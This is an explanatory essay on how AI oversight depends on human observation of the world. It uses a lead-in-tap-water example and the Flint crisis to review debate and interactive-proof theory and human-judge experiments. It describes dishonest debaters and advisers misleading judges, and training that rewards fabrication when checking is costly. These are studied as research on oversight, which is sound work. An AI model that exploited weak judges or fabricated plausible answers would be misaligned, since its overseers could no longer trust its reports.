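# AI oversight and its dependence on human observation of the world

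## The argument and the terms it uses

AI oversight is the work of judging what an artificial intelligence (AI) system says or does, in order to train it, correct it or decide whether to rely on it. Much of this work is deciding whether statements are true. An overseer can check some statements at a desk. For others, such as those about the state of a water supply, a labour market or a war, the overseer needs observations that someone has gone out and made. Newsrooms, statistical offices and survey programmes pay people to make them. Publishers and some economists now warn that AI is undermining the news business in particular. If they are right, overseers stand to lose a source of observations they depend on.

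### A claim about tap water

Suppose that a resident of an invented town asks an AI system whether the tap water is safe, and the system answers that it is, because lead is below the legal limit. Someone at the company that built the system has to mark this answer right or wrong, and the mark will help to train the next version. The system took its answer from an article in the local paper. The reporter took the figure from a laboratory's table, with one lead reading per address. The laboratory had something to measure because a technician spent the summer filling bottles at 1,000 taps. (A thousand is generous. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the EPA (2024), a system serving more than 100,000 people must sample at least 100 sites, and residents may fill the bottles themselves.)

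The overseer can compare the answer with the article in a minute, and another AI system could do it too. Comparing the article with the table is not much harder. Under the US rule that applied for most of the past few decades, a city passed if no more than 10 percent of its samples exceeded 15 parts per billion of lead, so the overseer can sort the column of lead results and see whether the reporter got it right.

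The EPA's protocol calls for bottles to be filled with water that has stood in the pipes for at least six hours. A technician who ran the tap first would usually get lower lead readings. *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*, by Pieper, Martin and colleagues, analysed water that residents of Flint, Michigan, had collected from 268 homes in August 2015. In the first litre from each tap, the 90th percentile was 26.8 parts per billion, far over the limit. After about a minute of flushing, it was 11.3 from the same taps, which would have passed. A table of readings alone doesn't show which water went into the bottle.

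In Flint, the table of results was also in doubt. The city had switched to river water without corrosion control in 2014, and officials reported that it complied with the lead rule. *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report* (2015), by the radio station Michigan Public, compares two versions of the city's 2015 results. The first had 71 samples and put Flint over the limit. State officials then told the city to drop two of them, with readings of 104 and 20, and the remaining 69 put it under. The state denied wrongdoing, saying that one home had a water filter and that the other site was a business, which the rules exclude. Whether or not the state was right to drop them, an overseer who had only the final table could have recalculated the percentile correctly and still found that Flint passed. The choice of homes was in doubt too. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group,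 used freedom-of-information requests to obtain documents showing that only 13 of the 71 homes came from the list of 100 that the city had tested a year earlier.

To find out, an overseer has to send someone back to the taps, perhaps to a few chosen at random. Even that is slow. *Independent Lead Testing in Flint, Michigan* (Masten and Doudrick, 2019) describes seven months of court-agreed monitoring in which teams visited more than 900 homes and obtained 56 accepted samples. Many houses were empty or had new pipes, and some residents saw no need for more testing. The teams also had to keep a custody form for every bottle and check the laboratory's accuracy by sending it disguised samples of known lead content.

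Good observations don't guarantee good oversight. According to Michigan Public (2016), an official task force found that the Michigan governor's office kept relying on incorrect information from two state departments despite months of complaints and mounting evidence from outside experts. The office changed course only when the departments acknowledged the problem.

### Observation, records and ground truth

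"The water is safe" is a claim about the world because its truth depends on facts outside the text, and calculation or definition alone can't settle it. The technician made a primary observation, which means first-hand contact with the thing in question by seeing it, measuring it, asking the people involved or obtaining the original document. Obtaining the original document counts because it may contain facts that no public source does, as the first version of the Flint results did.

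A record is any stored trace of earlier observation. The laboratory's table, the article, and much of the text that developers use to train language models are all records. Testimony is a person's statement of what they saw or did, which a listener who wasn't there must either trust or check some other way. A form that the technician signs to confirm that the water had stood for six hours is testimony, and the table is of little use without it.

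Ground truth, in machine learning, means the answers that people treat as correct when they train or grade a model. The phrase comes from remote sensing, where scientists used measurements made on the ground to calibrate instruments that observed from above. In machine learning, the accepted answers may be only loosely connected to measurements of the world. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), the researchers first graded model answers with a program that looked for matching words. The program was right 68.8 percent of the time. Among other errors, it failed to recognize "not a real syndrome" as a denial. The researchers replaced it with a mixture of programmed checks and a language model's classifications. One of the paper's authors then reviewed 80 items and agreed with the new grades on 75. The paper describes ground truth as "constructed through observation", and in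 the water case it is whatever the overseer writes in the box.

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system, usually with help from other AI systems. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds the condition that the judge should need far fewer resources than the system it supervises. In debate, one of the best-known methods, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner. Most of the theory assumes that the stronger system's advantage lies in computation. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think the advantage is more likely to come from the system having learned facts about the universe that people haven't. If so, a judge who can follow every step of an argument may still be unable to tell whether its premises are true.

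### What a computer can check

Mathematics and code are different, at least in part, because a proof assistant can check a formal proof line by line and a computer can run a program against its tests. Right answers are therefore easy to recognise, even when they were hard to find. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. Nobody can generate a hundred million lead readings that way, because numbers that a computer produced without measuring anything would not be readings.

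Many ordinary claims depend on both calculation and facts about the world. A computer can calculate that the 90th percentile of a column is 11.3, but each entry in the column is a claim about the world. Similarly, a computer can confirm that a hospital's software passes its tests, but checking whether those tests describe what the staff need requires knowledge of the hospital.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the classical methods for checking a powerful machine's work apply only to tasks with mathematically precise definitions. For other tasks, the paper adds an oracle, a source that the participants can question but not inspect. The oracle stands mainly for human judgement, but also for search results or the readings of a camera or sensor. Under the paper's debate protocols, for certain kinds of problem, the judge needs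 to ask the oracle only a small, fixed number of questions, however long the underlying computation, but someone or something still has to answer them.

Grouping human judgement with sensor readings also hides a difference that matters in the water example. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. That is reasonable for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of drafting a contract, because a clause means roughly what a competent court would take it to mean. It doesn't work for lead, because the amount of lead in the water doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

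### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Overseers must sometimes judge claims that no existing record settles.
2. Reasoning, debate or agreement among models cannot settle those claims without new observation.
3. Models cannot make enough of the needed observations in a way that overseers can trust, so people must.
4. Observation is costly and its results are cheap to copy, so it depends on institutions with fragile income.
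5. AI is weakening those institutions.

The conclusion is that, without new support, the ground truth for training and oversight will deteriorate.

Premise 1 is hard to deny as it stands, since pipes corrode and last year's table may not describe this year's water. But the word "sometimes" limits its force, because if only a small part of what overseers judge is like the tap water, the conclusion may be true but not matter much. Similarly, premise 3 depends on what "enough" and "trust" mean, and informed people probably disagree about it most.

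It is unclear which institutions premises 4 and 5 refer to. US water systems test for lead because federal rules require it, so the technician would keep her job even if an AI company took readers away from the local paper. But the town might lose the reporter who would have asked why two rows were missing. Flint is a mixed example even of that loss, because residents, university engineers and the ACLU did much of the investigating, and a public radio station reported it.

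The premises also leave out the step from bad ground truth to bad models. Lechner and colleagues show that in debate, the effect of a few wrong verdicts need not disappear during training. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the labels as it goes, *k* wrong labels cause roughly *k* extra mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. With debate, for any constant *d* above 1, there are problems that a learner can master with *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which *k* wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. These are worst cases built for a proof, and wrong verdicts may do less damage in real training.

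### Who has argued for it

AI researchers have supplied most of the support for the first two premises. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI judge limited to the material it is given cannot supply an outside observation missing from that material. The newer judges it surveys can gather evidence by running code, opening files or searching the web. This helps a great deal when the claim concerns a computer, but when it concerns the water, a web search only finds more records. Agreement among several models adds little assurance either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more alike than human ones. If five models all learned from the same article, their agreement gives the overseer no more evidence than that article does.

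The economic half of the argument goes back to 1980, when Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that if market prices reflected all available information, nobody would have a reason to pay for gathering it. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that his work with Màxim Ventura-Bolet extends this reasoning to AI. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) treats news as a public good whose producers depend on visits from readers, and finds that AI can leave society with less truthful information by keeping readers away. This result depends on weak regulation. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) similarly qualifies a related model in which knowledge collapses, saying this happens only if people cut their own efforts sharply once AI meets their immediate needs.

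Publishers make the case most loudly. In *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, a 2026 speech, A. G. Sulzberger said that the New York Times's output had cost more than $2 billion the previous year, and said of AI products, "They mine the public record but struggle to add to it." A columnist in the National Law Review's *Every AI Answer Needs a Byline* (2026) wrote of journalism that "our product is new facts". Both may be right, but they also have a financial interest in the argument. Sulzberger's company is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity over the use of its articles and has signed licensing deals of its own, so it gains if courts and AI companies come to see reporting as indispensable. Not every publisher reports the same damage. Rhett Ayers Butler, who founded the nonprofit environmental newsroom Mongabay, agrees that AI cannot observe the world directly,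 but he says ChatGPT has become one of his site's largest sources of visitors outside Google, and that readers who come from chatbots stay longer than others.

The strongest rival view is that machines will soon observe the world for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect AI agents to learn mainly from their own experience, by monitoring environmental sensors, operating telescopes remotely and running experiments with robotic arms, with rewards based on measured results instead of a human rater's opinion. They accept something close to premise 2, since they warn that an agent without such contact with the world will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge, but they reject the idea that people must do the observing. In the invented town, a lead sensor under every sink would replace the technician and give the overseer far more than 1,000 readings every day, at little cost per reading.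 The overseer would still want to know who installed the sensors and whether anyone had checked them against a water sample. In their newspaper article *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* (2026), Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet write that people are still better at investigative research but that the advantage may narrow. If it narrows far enough, premise 3 fails, and the decline of newsrooms, however bad for other reasons, would matter much less to the oversight of AI.

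## Why reasoning over existing records cannot settle new facts

Premise 2 rests on a comparison between two versions of the invented town. In one, the technician let the water stand in the pipes before she filled each bottle, and the readings are sound. In the other, the water is worse, but she was in a hurry, ran the taps first and got exactly the same numbers. The signed forms, the laboratory's table and the local paper's article are identical in both towns. An overseer who has only these documents will therefore reach the same verdict in both, whatever the method, and in one of them the verdict will be wrong.

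If two towns have the same table of records but different facts, more reasoning can't tell them apart, because it starts from the same table in both. Adding more models doesn't help either if they have all read that table. Even a model that somehow knew the true story may not reveal it, since a dishonest model in the second town can write, word for word, what an honest model would write in the first.

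This argument shows that the overseer can't be right in both towns, but the overseer may still be able to make a good guess. If technicians rarely cut corners, "the table is sound" will usually be correct, though somebody must have checked some technicians to know that they rarely do. The argument also applies only when both worlds leave the same records, and real shortcuts often leave traces. A technician who runs the taps can visit more homes in a day than one who has to arrive before anyone has used the water, so the times on her forms might reveal the shortcut. A model that reads every form may well notice this when no person would have looked, and then nobody needs to go back to the taps. In Flint, for example, the first version of the city's results was already on file.

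*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* uses the same idea to prove a theorem about training. Suppose a user asks what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study of mitochondrial decay. An honest model should answer if the study exists and decline if there is no such researcher. But if looking up the study takes more work than the supervisor can do, the supervisor sees the same plausible answer in both cases and gives it the same reward, so training pushes the model in the same direction in both. The paper adds that supervisors tend to prefer a plausible answer to a refusal, which favours fabrication. The result holds for models of any size, as long as the supervisor can't do enough checking to tell the cases apart. The paper limits its claims to the supervision of systems already in use, because people who label training data may be able to take as long as they need.

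The paper proposes showing the supervisor more than the text, in particular how uncertain the model was about each word it wrote. This signal ranks a good answer above a bad one about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It is useful when a model is making something up, but it probably wouldn't help in the water example, where the model accurately repeats a false table.

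### Proofs, debates and oracles

Computer scientists have studied weak checkers and powerful helpers for decades, and their results quantify the two-worlds argument. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true by answering the verifier's questions. In a good protocol, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept any true statement (completeness), and no prover has more than a small chance of getting the verifier to accept a false one (soundness). Such protocols let a verifier with little time check the results of some computations that might take exponentially longer to run.

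A debate has two provers, usually called Alice and Bob. In the simplest protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes out every step of her calculation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. If Alice has made a mistake, an honest Bob can point to it and win; otherwise, any step he picks will pass. In a variant, Alice states where the calculation stood halfway through, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half, so 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one.

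Some steps query the oracle for a fact or judgement from outside the calculation. Suppose Alice argues that the town passes the lead rule. The first 1,000 lines of her argument each give the lead reading at one address, and the remaining lines sort and count the readings. The verifier can check the count at a desk if Bob disputes it, but if he disputes the reading at 14 Mill Lane, somebody has to find out how much lead is in the water there.

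Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any calculation that takes a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. If the calculation takes *T* steps, the honest debater does on the order of *T* log *T* work, only slightly more than the calculation itself. The verifier's time grows with log *T*, and the number of oracle queries it makes does not depend on *T*.

The theorem requires that the debaters really compete, that the one with the right answer plays well, that the oracle answers correctly, and that a person with enough patience could, in principle, have checked the whole calculation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic. Experiments are needed to test whether real models and judges behave as the theory requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*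 points out that even a correct verdict doesn't determine which true evidence the judge sees.

People disagree and measurements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second protocol for an oracle whose answers are partly random. One of their examples is a review of studies on caffeine and learning that must exclude any study with a clear flaw. Alice might predict that three quarters of human raters would call a study flawed. If Bob objects, the verifier polls raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

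The number of samples the verifier needs depends on *K*, which measures how far the final answer can move when the oracle's probabilities move a little. It needs 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. For *K* = 1, that is about 20 million. If each sample were a bottle of water drawn after six hours of standing in the same pipe, collecting them would take more than 13,000 years. Constants in proofs are usually larger than necessary, and a real system could probably manage with far fewer samples. But "constant" means only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the calculation.

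The number of queries also can't fall to zero. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. For a calculation with a million elementary operations, 23 bits are enough. The judge reads 20 to see which operation Bob is pointing to and three to check it, so at most two of the 23 are facts from outside the debate. They also prove that if the answer depends on *n* facts, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, which is about 10 for 1,000 facts. A judge who reads *b* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2^*b* different places, and the judge must be able to reach all *n* facts. For the town, this means that the overseer may need to visit only one tap, but must be able to visit whichever tap Bob names.

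### What the debaters must already know

Bob can point to 14 Mill Lane only if he knows the reading there is wrong. The theory meets this condition by giving the debaters access to the facts. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, both debaters see the entire input. In the 2023 paper, they can query the oracle, and only the verifier's queries count towards the amount of human judgement required.

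Brown-Cohen and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that a pre-trained model already has extensive knowledge of human judgement, and so can predict what a human rater would answer. That may well hold for contracts, since a model trained on many of them can probably guess how a lawyer would read a clause. But existing text doesn't contain the lead level at a tap that nobody has tested, so somebody has to measure it and give Bob the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their assumption may attribute too much power to AI systems, and leave open whether approximate access to the oracle would be enough for the debaters.

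Debate therefore reduces how much the judge has to observe, but somebody must still make the observations needed to know the answer. If neither debater has any information about the taps beyond the table, Bob can do no better than name an address at random, and the debate becomes a spot check. After training, even the spot check disappears, because the paper proposes running the debate without human feedback and trusting Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If Bob has only the same false table as Alice, he has no reason to object.

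### Why one prover is not enough

Since the second debater needs to know so much, questioning a single system would be simpler. The most famous results about interactive proofs use only one prover, but they depend on rewriting the problem as algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes the product *xy*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. A long logical formula becomes a polynomial, which also has a value when *x* is some other number, such as 2 or 7,000. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the verifier can pick a point at random, and a prover who has lied about the polynomial will almost certainly give a wrong value there.

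This method fails when the formula contains a question for the oracle. The question "Is the lead at house number *x* above the limit?" has an answer for every house in the town but none at the random point, because there is no house there. The same problem arises with a human judge, who can answer questions but whose judgment nobody can write out as a formula.

In computer science, a result relativises if it stays true when everyone involved can consult an oracle. The basic result about debate relativises, unlike the classical single-prover results, because the debaters never have to re-encode the question. They take turns narrowing it down, and at the end the oracle answers an ordinary question, such as one about a house. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, requires relativisation of any interactive proof meant to be relevant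 to AI safety.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, study calculations that consult a random oracle, whose answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses. They prove that some of these calculations, taking *t* steps, have no single-prover protocol in which the verifier makes far fewer than *t* queries. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange messages over many rounds, or if cheating provers are assumed to have limited computing power.

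The proof is a formal version of the two-worlds argument, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a calculation whose result depends on *t* different answers from the oracle.
2. Take a world in which the prover's claim is true, and flip one of the *t* answers, chosen at random, so that the claim becomes false.
3. In the false world, let the prover run the honest prover's program but feed it the original answer in place of the flipped one. Its messages are now identical to those in the true world.
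4. The verifier can notice the difference only by asking the oracle about the flipped answer. A verifier who asks about a small part of the *t* answers will usually miss it.

A random oracle is an extreme case, because none of its answers gives any information about another. Taps are probably not like that, since houses of the same age on the same main are likely to have similar pipes. Chen and colleagues study the opposite extreme, in which the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, so the verifier needs only one query. They note that any database can be put into this form, and suggest the web as an example. But the conversion requires all the entries to exist already. It could make a calculation based on the laboratory's table easy to check, but it can't be applied to taps that nobody has measured.

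Another way around the impossibility result is to trust whoever made the observation. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) propose that the oracle attach a digital signature to each answer. A laboratory, for example, would sign its test results, and anyone with its public key could confirm that a result is genuine without repeating the test. The prover can then use the signed results to prove a claim while keeping the underlying data secret. Without signatures this is impossible in general, because a verifier can't ask a laboratory about a secret molecule without submitting the molecule. The scheme assumes that the signer signs only genuine answers and keeps the signing key private. In the town, a signature would reveal whether a reading had been altered after it left the laboratory, but not that the technician had run the tap.

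### How many taps to check

The main result of Chen and colleagues applies to calculations that are ε-robust, meaning that the output stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the oracle's answers is wrong. One prover is enough for these calculations, and the verifier needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε. In the most efficient version, the prover first commits to a full list of the oracle's answers, using a cryptographic fingerprint that makes later changes detectable. The prover then shows that the output follows from the list, and the verifier compares a few randomly chosen entries with the oracle's answers. If they match, most of the list is probably right, which is enough when the calculation is robust.

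Suppose the town's table has 1,000 readings, 50 of them above the limit, and the town passes unless more than 100 are above it. To make a failing town pass, somebody would have had to falsify more than 50 readings, or just over 5 percent of the table. An overseer picks 60 addresses at random and has each reading checked. If 5 percent of the readings are false, each check has a 95 percent chance of landing on a true one, so the chance that all 60 miss the false ones is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. With 20 checks the chance would be 36 percent, and with 90 it would be just under 1 percent. Sixty checks would work about as well for a city with a million taps.

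If the claim is that no home exceeds the limit, a single false reading can overturn it, and 60 checks have only a 6 percent chance of finding that reading. Finding it with 95 percent probability would take 950 checks. A single false reading can also overturn a claim that the town passes if the table shows exactly 100 homes above the limit. Flint's results were similarly close, since two samples decided whether the city passed.

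*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between robust and fragile claims in debate. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it, so checking one at random from her two thirds catches her with probability at least 1/4. If she instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper is enough to make it false, and Bob has to check all 50 to be sure of catching it.

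For any way of combining evidence, Li and colleagues define a number ρ such that one well-chosen random check catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with two thirds of the papers, ρ is 4. For a claim that all *n* items are fine, ρ is *n*. When each piece of evidence rests on further evidence, the number of repetitions needed grows by a factor of roughly ρ with each level. With three levels, 99 items at each step and ρ equal to 4, it is on the order of 4³, or 64, whereas checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, checks.

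Their protocol lets Bob object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. They consider this a natural restriction, because people should be suspicious of an argument that fails if one of many fuzzy judgements is wrong. This seems right for a literature review, but it is more awkward for safety, where the important claims often have the form "none of these is dangerous". Alice could be telling the truth when she says that no home exceeds the limit, and still lose if she has no sturdier argument. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, accept a similar limitation. Their protocol gives no answer when a conclusion is too unstable, which is safe, but they acknowledge that it wouldn't be very useful if this happened often.

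Li and colleagues also prove that, for fragile claims, a helpful opponent doesn't reduce the total number of observations needed. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker and count the observations both make. For the claim that none of 1,000 homes exceeds the limit, a checker that makes 60 observations can be at most 6 percentage points more likely to accept the claim when it is true than in the hardest case where it is false. To be right at least 95 percent of the time in both cases, the judge and Bob need at least 900 observations between them. The judge in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol can make so few observations because Bob has already made the rest.

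Even for robust claims, the arithmetic leaves out some practical difficulties. Sixty checks can be slow to complete. The court-agreed monitoring in Flint took seven months to collect about that many samples, and a bottle filled in November doesn't show exactly what came out of the tap in July. The town also must not control which addresses are tested. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* raises a similar problem for conversations with a language model, whose answers can influence which question the person asks next. Any limit on the chance of accepting a false claim therefore has to hold however the conversation has gone so far.

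Removed entries are harder to detect than false ones because random checks of a table cover only the entries still in it. To find the two samples that Flint dropped, for example, an overseer would need the original list of samples, and they couldn't recreate that list by testing the water again.

### Observers who make mistakes

The tap example has so far assumed that whoever visits the tap reports the right answer. Buhl and colleagues, who sketch how a company might argue that an AI research assistant trained by debate is safe to use, list "good human input" among their key assumptions, meaning that people must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they are actually asked in debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results still hold when an oracle is wrong on some questions.

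In theory, a debate can tolerate wrong answers if they are rare enough. Suppose people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The rules can then let one debater, Bob, replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a share ε of the total, with whatever he likes. If his opponent, Alice, can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of answers being right. With debaters of unlimited ability, she wins exactly when there is an argument that holds up under every possible set of errors of that size.

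The share of human answers that are wrong depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters ask questions that nobody would normally ask. A dishonest debater has a reason to look for questions that people get wrong, and on those the error rate could be close to 100 percent. Measuring errors against ordinary questions can also give Bob too much power. All the questions that anyone could ask about one town's water are a tiny fraction of the questions that people answer. Even if Bob can change only a very small fraction ε of the answers, he might be able to change every answer about the water, and then Alice could never establish anything about it.

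A more basic objection is that nobody can measure ε without correct answers to compare the human ones with. No such answers exist for many of the questions on which overseers most want help.

One partial reply is that people usually give better answers with more time, expertise and colleagues, so a developer could roughly estimate how often quick answers are wrong by comparing them with those of a larger, more expert team given more time. This works only if the developer knows which questions to sample, and it misses any mistake that the larger team also makes. Another partial reply is that the developer could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. This gives the widest safety margin that still lets the work get done, but that margin may be smaller than the true error rate.

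The objection seems less damaging for lead than for matters of judgement, because it is possible to test the people who measure lead, as the monitoring teams in Flint did with disguised samples. But someone had to prepare those samples and measure the lead in them, taking more care than the laboratory would with an ordinary sample. Peer prediction, which scores people's reports against one another, is an attempt to do without such tests.

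## What oversight experiments show about access to evidence

In theory, a judge who observes very little can still reach the right verdict if the debaters know the facts and debate well. Since 2023, several research groups have tested this with real judges, and their results depend a good deal on what they let the judge see.

### Judges who could not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave two debaters a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and a question about it with two possible answers. One debater had to argue for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. The judge saw the question, the answers and the arguments, but not the story. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so the judge knew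 they were word for word, but anything else a debater wrote could be a lie. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or took a small penalty to continue.

Other judges questioned a single adviser, who had also read the story. Half of the time, the researchers told this adviser to argue for the wrong answer, and the judge didn't know when. All 19 participants worked at New York University, and 12 of them were undergraduates on its debating team. People judged all 413 sessions, and either people or the language model GPT-4 did the arguing.

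*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection, but language models made all the arguments. For the main results, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one people made 953 judgements in the final phase. Language models also served as judges. Some judges saw only the question and answers.

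| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

When people did the arguing, debate worked better than a single adviser, even though judges saw on average only 3.5 percent of the story in debates, compared with 5.8 percent with a single adviser. Michael and colleagues suggest that when an opponent who has read the story doesn't dispute a claim, the judge can give it some credit without seeing a quotation. A single adviser has no opponent who could dispute the claims, so the judge keeps asking for more text.

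Judges were no more accurate when GPT-4 debated than when it was a single adviser, probably because it was bad at lying. As a single adviser, it left judges with the right answer 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong one, and only 74 percent when it argued for the right one. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. Khan and colleagues later found that making advisers more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy, while making debaters more persuasive raised it.

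### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues also removed the quotations in a test with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge's accuracy fell both in debate and with a single adviser, because models arguing for the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was higher when the models could use only quotations than when they could also make their own arguments. The researchers didn't repeat this test with human judges, but they limit all their conclusions to settings where debaters can provide verified evidence. Otherwise, they write, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge couldn't discover the deception.

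The quotation checker only tested whether the quoted words appeared in the text, and model judges sometimes accepted quotations that had failed the test, despite instructions to ignore them. For a short story, this test is nearly all a judge needs, because the text determines what happened to the characters and so can't be wrong about them. A laboratory's table can be wrong about the water it describes, so experiments with stories leave out the step at which Flint's results went wrong.

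### Sources that the judge could not open

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, moved from fiction to disputed claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that talking can launch droplets that stay in the air for several minutes. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views, and half were sceptics, who believed that people had made the virus and that masks or vaccines didn't work. Copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim and cited web pages, which the judges could not open. The researchers had given the models both reliable pages and misinformation so that each side had something to cite.

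Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 percent before the debate to 70.1 percent after it. Across 448 sessions with a single adviser, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. In 140 of those sessions, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and the judge changed their mind about half the time. Debate's advantage was 15 points for judges with mainstream views and about 5 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' figure could be due to chance.

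These figures may slightly overstate debate's advantage. The researchers ran the single-adviser sessions first and then picked 51 of the 68 participants to judge the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully, so the debate judges were a select group with some practice. Still, their accuracy before each debate was only about two points higher than in the earlier sessions, so selection probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

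Seventy percent is below the 88 percent that people reached in Khan and colleagues' debates. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but part of the gap may be because a quotation can be genuine even when the web page it comes from is misleading. A judge who sees two conflicting sources needs to know how the facts in each were obtained. In this study, even the sources were not the original web text, because GPT-4o had expanded a search engine's short extracts to give the debaters enough material to cite.

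Rahman and colleagues then used 184 claims about the climate, with language models as the only judges. Advisers with the wrong answer again made the judges much less accurate. Accuracy was steadier with debate, although it sometimes depended on which debater spoke first.

### Judges who could see the whole task

In these experiments, a debater could help just by showing the judge something new. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that advantage by giving the judge the whole task and the proposed solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct.

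Debate helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, adding 7 to 16 points to macro-F1, a score for how well the judge sorts right solutions from wrong ones. It made no clear difference in the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions, and where the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that didn't benefit, checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31 percent. Elasky and colleagues describe such judges as summarising the critic's testimony when they should have been verifying it.

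A judge of computer code can avoid this mistake because the code contains everything it needs to check an objection. If the critic objects that a program fails when its input is empty, the judge can work through that case using only the code, but a judge with only a table of lead readings can't check objections this way.

Elasky and colleagues also point out that in experiments with stories, debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. This suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason. They propose debate as a source of rewards for training stronger models, but they measured only whether the judge's labels were correct and did not train a model on them. A single objection from the critic helped about as much as a full debate, so the method could take fairly little compute.

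### Judges with a search engine

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let people look things up. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability, then read GPT-4's answer, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer.

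The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73 percent of the time and the others 74 percent, roughly what they would have scored by agreeing with GPT-4 every time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Offering the last 39 participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and participants may have trusted the conclusion more each time they confirmed one of them.

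Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73 percent overall. Two of them got nearly 90 percent, better than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored only 50 and 58 percent. Ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion, but the two high scores suggest that a good researcher could find most of the answers online, and that a lack of records doesn't explain why the others did worse.

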